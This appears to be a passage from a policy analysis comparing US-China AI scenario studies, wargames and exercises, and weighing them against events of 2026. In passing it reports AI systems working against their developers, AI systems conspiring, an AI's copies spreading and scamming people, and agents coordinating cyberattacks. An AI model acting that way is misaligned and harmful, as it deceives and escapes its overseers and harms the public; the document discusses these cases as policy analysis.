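The same agreement therefore gains useful time in only one of the two endings. Governments could improve the odds of the better ending by giving trusted outside scientists access to unreleased models, as safety experts ask them to do in Unstable pause. Washington and Beijing refuse because the models might reveal military secrets.

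"Arms race" begins with similar technology but a different political decision. In the second half of 2026, the American president secretly brings the three leading laboratories together in government data centres. China finds out, merges its own companies into a national consortium and in 2027 steals American model weights with help from an insider. The United States says nothing in public and prepares covert retaliation. By February 2028, the two countries are attacking the power supplies of each other's data centres.

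In one scenario, China's president publicly proposes a joint pause on military AI in July 2028 and links it to Taiwan. Britain and India offer to help negotiate. Washington refuses because nobody could verify the pause, and its refusal leads to a crisis in both of the scenario's endings.

In Hot war, Chinese troops land on Taiwan a month later. Both militaries have largely automated their command systems, so retaliatory strikes begin within seconds, and the fighting soon reaches data centres in the United States and China. In Multipolar world, China surrounds the island with ships instead. The Americans have time to issue a 72-hour ultimatum, China threatens to use nuclear weapons, and the two reach a bargain. Each pauses some military AI projects, and auditors from other countries move into the main data centres. The EU, which helps run the inspections, then insists on having its own advanced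 AI.

The two endings depend on having time for a human decision. The understanding that Bessent described after Shenzhen is therefore relevant, despite its vague wording. A commitment to keep people in charge of major operations would directly address the automated retaliation in Hot war, but only if it covered the fast defensive systems that start such exchanges. Bessent's narrower version might not cover them.

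CFG originally assumed that a state-backed AI race would end in acute conflict. Reviewers argued that the powers might instead settle into a long, tense standoff, so CFG added that as a second ending. This was a good use of reviewers, but it shows that the endings came from discussion rather than calculation.

### Stopping, racing and slowing down

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that warns of extinction from AI, describe four trajectories based on government strategy. Governments could build an "off switch", the technical and legal means to halt dangerous development everywhere. The United States could run a national project and try to control AI worldwide. Governments could leave companies mostly alone. Rivals could hold one another back by threatening sabotage, as in the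 MAIM proposal.

Barnett and Scher think every path except the off switch carries an unacceptable risk, largely because they believe developers don't know how to control superhuman AI. A reader who expects scientists to solve that problem in time, as they do in Licensed utopia, will rank the four paths differently. But the off switch has some value even for people who are unsure, because governments can build it before deciding whether to use it.

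*AI 2027* splits into two endings at a decision made inside the United States. Researchers at the leading AI company, which is fictional, find evidence that their newest system is working against them. A small committee of company leaders and officials, who know that China is only months behind, has to decide whether to continue. In the "race" ending they continue and humanity loses control, while in the "slowdown" ending they switch to a system they can understand better. The size of the lead matters because it determines how long the committee believes it can pause without being overtaken.

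### When people play the parts

A scenario's author decides what every character does. Exercises reduce that control because players may refuse a deal that looked obvious on paper or find one nobody had thought of.

The longest series is Intelligence Rising, a game in which teams play governments and AI companies. In 2024, Ross Gruetzemacher, Avin and two colleagues reported on 43 games played over four years, drawing on the facilitators' experience. Teams often fell into destabilising races. They also reached international agreements, which then came under strain, and unexpected crises could change the course of a whole game. Cybersecurity mattered a lot, since a lead is worth less if a rival can steal the model. Players also struggled to reconcile the interests of companies and governments.

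RAND's Day After AGI exercises put participants in an American national security meeting. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Participants first learned from US intelligence that China's Communist Party was starting a $200 billion programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company claimed to have crossed a threshold for AGI and asked for direct government support. Someone playing the National Security Advisor led the discussion, and participants recommended to the president how to respond.

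The players had to judge whether the technical claims were true before they could agree on much else. They often favoured investing in American AI and relaxing energy rules, and some suggested giving laboratories access to sensitive or even classified data. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage recommended more aggressive action, even at some risk to stability with China, while those more worried about the technology itself were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China.

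All the players faced the same Chinese programme, so differences in their beliefs explain much of their disagreement. This fits the earlier game models, in which a government's choice depends on its estimate of the danger and the prize. In the exercise, players' views on how fast to act depended on how much time they thought was left, which depended on what they meant by AGI, so two officials could read the same intelligence report and disagree about whether the emergency had begun.

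*AI National Security Scenarios* comes from a one-day workshop that CIGI, a Canadian think tank, ran in spring 2025 with the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister. CIGI urges governments to act immediately. Participants can discuss several futures in a day, but they have little chance to see how a rival would respond to their decisions.

Exercises are weak evidence of how often something would happen. If nobody orders a pre-emptive attack in six independent runs, the true chance per run could still be as high as 39 per cent, because at that rate six runs in a row without an attack would occur about one time in twenty. With 43 games without an attack, the limit falls to about 7 per cent. These limits apply only to similar players in a similar game. Volunteers may be bolder than real leaders because they know that no one will die and that the session ends at a fixed time.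 A team that breaks a promise in the final hour also faces no retaliation, which is the last-round problem in repeated games.

The RAND exercise is also limited as evidence about two rivals, because its players advised an American president and the Chinese programme was scripted. It can show how American advisers might misread China, but not how Chinese leaders would respond. An exercise with experienced Chinese officials in the Chinese roles would be more informative, although they might play cautiously in front of foreigners.

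### The conditions side by side

The studies cover many of the same conditions but don't always agree about their effects.

| Condition | Pavel and colleagues | Centre for Future Generations | Other studies and exercises | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of progress | Rapid change leaves governments little time to adapt | Rivalry fades if progress stalls | Players who saw little time favoured bolder action | Broad |
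| Size of the lead | A big American lead brings dominance or war | China acts when it fears falling behind for good | A short lead makes slowing down harder in *AI 2027* | Conflict |
| Number of developers | A few can be restricted, many cannot | A few licensed firms are easier to inspect but gain power | Company and government interests clash in games | Broad |
| A visible accident | Can lead to a treaty that both sides evade | Can lead to diplomacy or only to better defences | Crises redirect games | On importance, not direction |
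| Ability to verify | Patchy checks leave suspicion | Washington rejects a pause it can't check | Barnett and Scher want the means to enforce a halt built early | Strong |
| Domestic politics | Unrest can weaken the United States abroad | Public fear brings restraint in one story, and protests fail in another | GO-Science leaves new policy out | Conflict |
| Trust between leaders | Distrust leads both to cheat | A narrow deal survives distrust for two years | Agreements in games come under strain | Partial |

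The conflict over the lead also appears within CFG's own work, though less openly. In its method, CFG describes a small American lead as a source of volatility. In the Arms race story, however, China has caught up by June 2027, and the worst crisis comes a year later, when Beijing expects the United States to pull away for good. The race models in an earlier section support a large lead because it lets the leader be careful, but they leave out a rival that can attack instead of trying to catch up.

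Accidents also have different effects within a single set of scenarios. After the Nova breach, governments cooperate. In Decentralised mayhem, waves of cyberattacks lead the United States, the EU and China to pass similar laws against publishing powerful models, but the countries that attend the next summit are mostly Western. In Take-off, terrorists release an engineered virus at an airport, and governments tighten biosecurity while AI development continues at full speed. In the Nova breach, unlike the other events, the AI system itself caused the harm, and it belonged to an identifiable American company whose government could act at once.

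Agreement among the studies is weaker evidence than it looks because their authors influenced one another. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who worked on *AI 2027*, also advised CFG, which used some of that project's projections of computing power. RAND's Jeff Alstott advised CFG too, and Pavel and colleagues thank him in their report, which also cites *AI 2027* for its account of how AI systems might conspire. If these people share a mistaken assumption, such as that AI will soon automate AI research, it will appear in several studies.

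### The conditions in late 2026

CFG put diplomacy and an arms race in separate scenarios, but by November 2026 the United States and China had parts of both, with a planned incident channel from the diplomacy scenario and tighter chip controls from the arms race scenario. The scenarios still have some use, since the two powers could still move decisively towards either. But signs of both can appear in the same week, so a government that waits to see which scenario it is in before preparing may wait too long.

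Progress has been too fast for the Plateau scenario's original timetable, though a plateau could still come later. CFG imagined that AI would level off by late 2026 and that agents would still lose track of long tasks. By then, hundreds of OpenAI's agents had coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, and the head of Anthropic was asking the industry to slow down. It is harder to judge whether AI already makes AI research three times faster, which is CFG's threshold for automation, because most of the evidence comes from the developers.

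Events have also weakened CFG's reason for ruling out an arms race before AI automates research. Washington began restricting advanced chips in 2022, long before anyone claimed that AI could do most of a researcher's job, so governments didn't need automated research to treat AI as a matter of national security. CFG's strict definition of an arms race also requires both governments to launch very large projects aimed at a decisive advantage, and the public evidence doesn't establish that they have.

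The American lead is probably smaller in models than in chipmaking, judging by McGuire's and Bessent's estimates. In the Arms race scenario, China steals a model as good as America's best but struggles to run it efficiently on Chinese chips. Something similar may already be happening without stolen weights, if Chinese companies copied American models' answers as widely as the three US agencies allege.

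A short American lead in models and a long one in chips could encourage both governments to take risks. Washington may fear losing its advantage unless it hurries, and Beijing may fear that the chip gap will become permanent. The November rule on rented computing adds to Beijing's fear. Trump's suggestion that the United States might sell Blackwell chips in two or three years could ease that fear, since a rival that expects restrictions to loosen has less reason to act in the meantime. If RAND's Pearl Harbor comparison is sound, such assurances may matter more for avoiding war than the exact size of the lead.

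Both countries still have several competing developers. Six American companies signed the White House Accord, and the US agencies accused six Chinese ones of copying. There is no public evidence that Washington has merged American laboratories into the secret project that CFG dated to the second half of 2026, although a secret project would be hard to rule out. Building a frontier model still takes far more chips than most groups can get, which is the condition The Corked Bottle requires. More groups can use one, however, and the Artex breaches of US agencies are closer to The Wild Frontier.

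A visible accident came more than a year earlier than CFG imagined. The real agents also broke into more important systems than Nova's copies did, yet the political response was weaker. In the story, the president asks companies to stop deploying AI, whereas Trump left the companies to pause on their own. The response may have been weaker partly because the real agents mostly attacked organisations that few voters had heard of, while Nova's copies sent scams to ordinary people. The incident channel resembles the hotline in the story, though the July attack was at most one of the reasons for creating the channel.

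The scenarios match the events of 2026 most closely on verification. The United States and China still have no agreed way to check each other's promises on frontier AI. Washington gained some information when it required licences for large amounts of rented computing, because data centres must now find out which Chinese companies use their chips. But this helps only the United States, and the controls also make Beijing less willing to share information. Limits on what companies release, as in the narrow deal in Diplomacy, may be an easier place to start, because each government could monitor them from public releases without entering a laboratory.

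Domestic politics has moved away from the Diplomacy scenario, in which frightened citizens push their governments to cooperate. American bills on incident reporting stalled, while members of both the administration and the opposition pressed for tougher controls on China. Federal policy most resembles the path in which governments mostly leave companies alone, except that officials intervene abruptly when they see a threat to national security, as they did with Anthropic's models in June. Because CAISI is short of money, officials would also struggle to determine whether a company's claim is true, which was the first question RAND's players faced.

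Trump and Xi are on better terms than the leaders in either scenario. They were due to hold their fourth meeting in December, while CFG's presidents use their hotline despite "deep mutual distrust". Good personal relations may help officials get meetings, but the studies give little reason to rely on them. CFG's agreement lasts for two years because each side can see whether the other is complying, and it weakens soon after a new American president takes office. RAND's treaty has broader terms and monitors in the data centres, but both governments still cheat. An understanding that depends on two leaders and has no published text would have neither the visible limits of CFG's agreement nor the monitors of RAND's treaty to sustain it after one leader left office.
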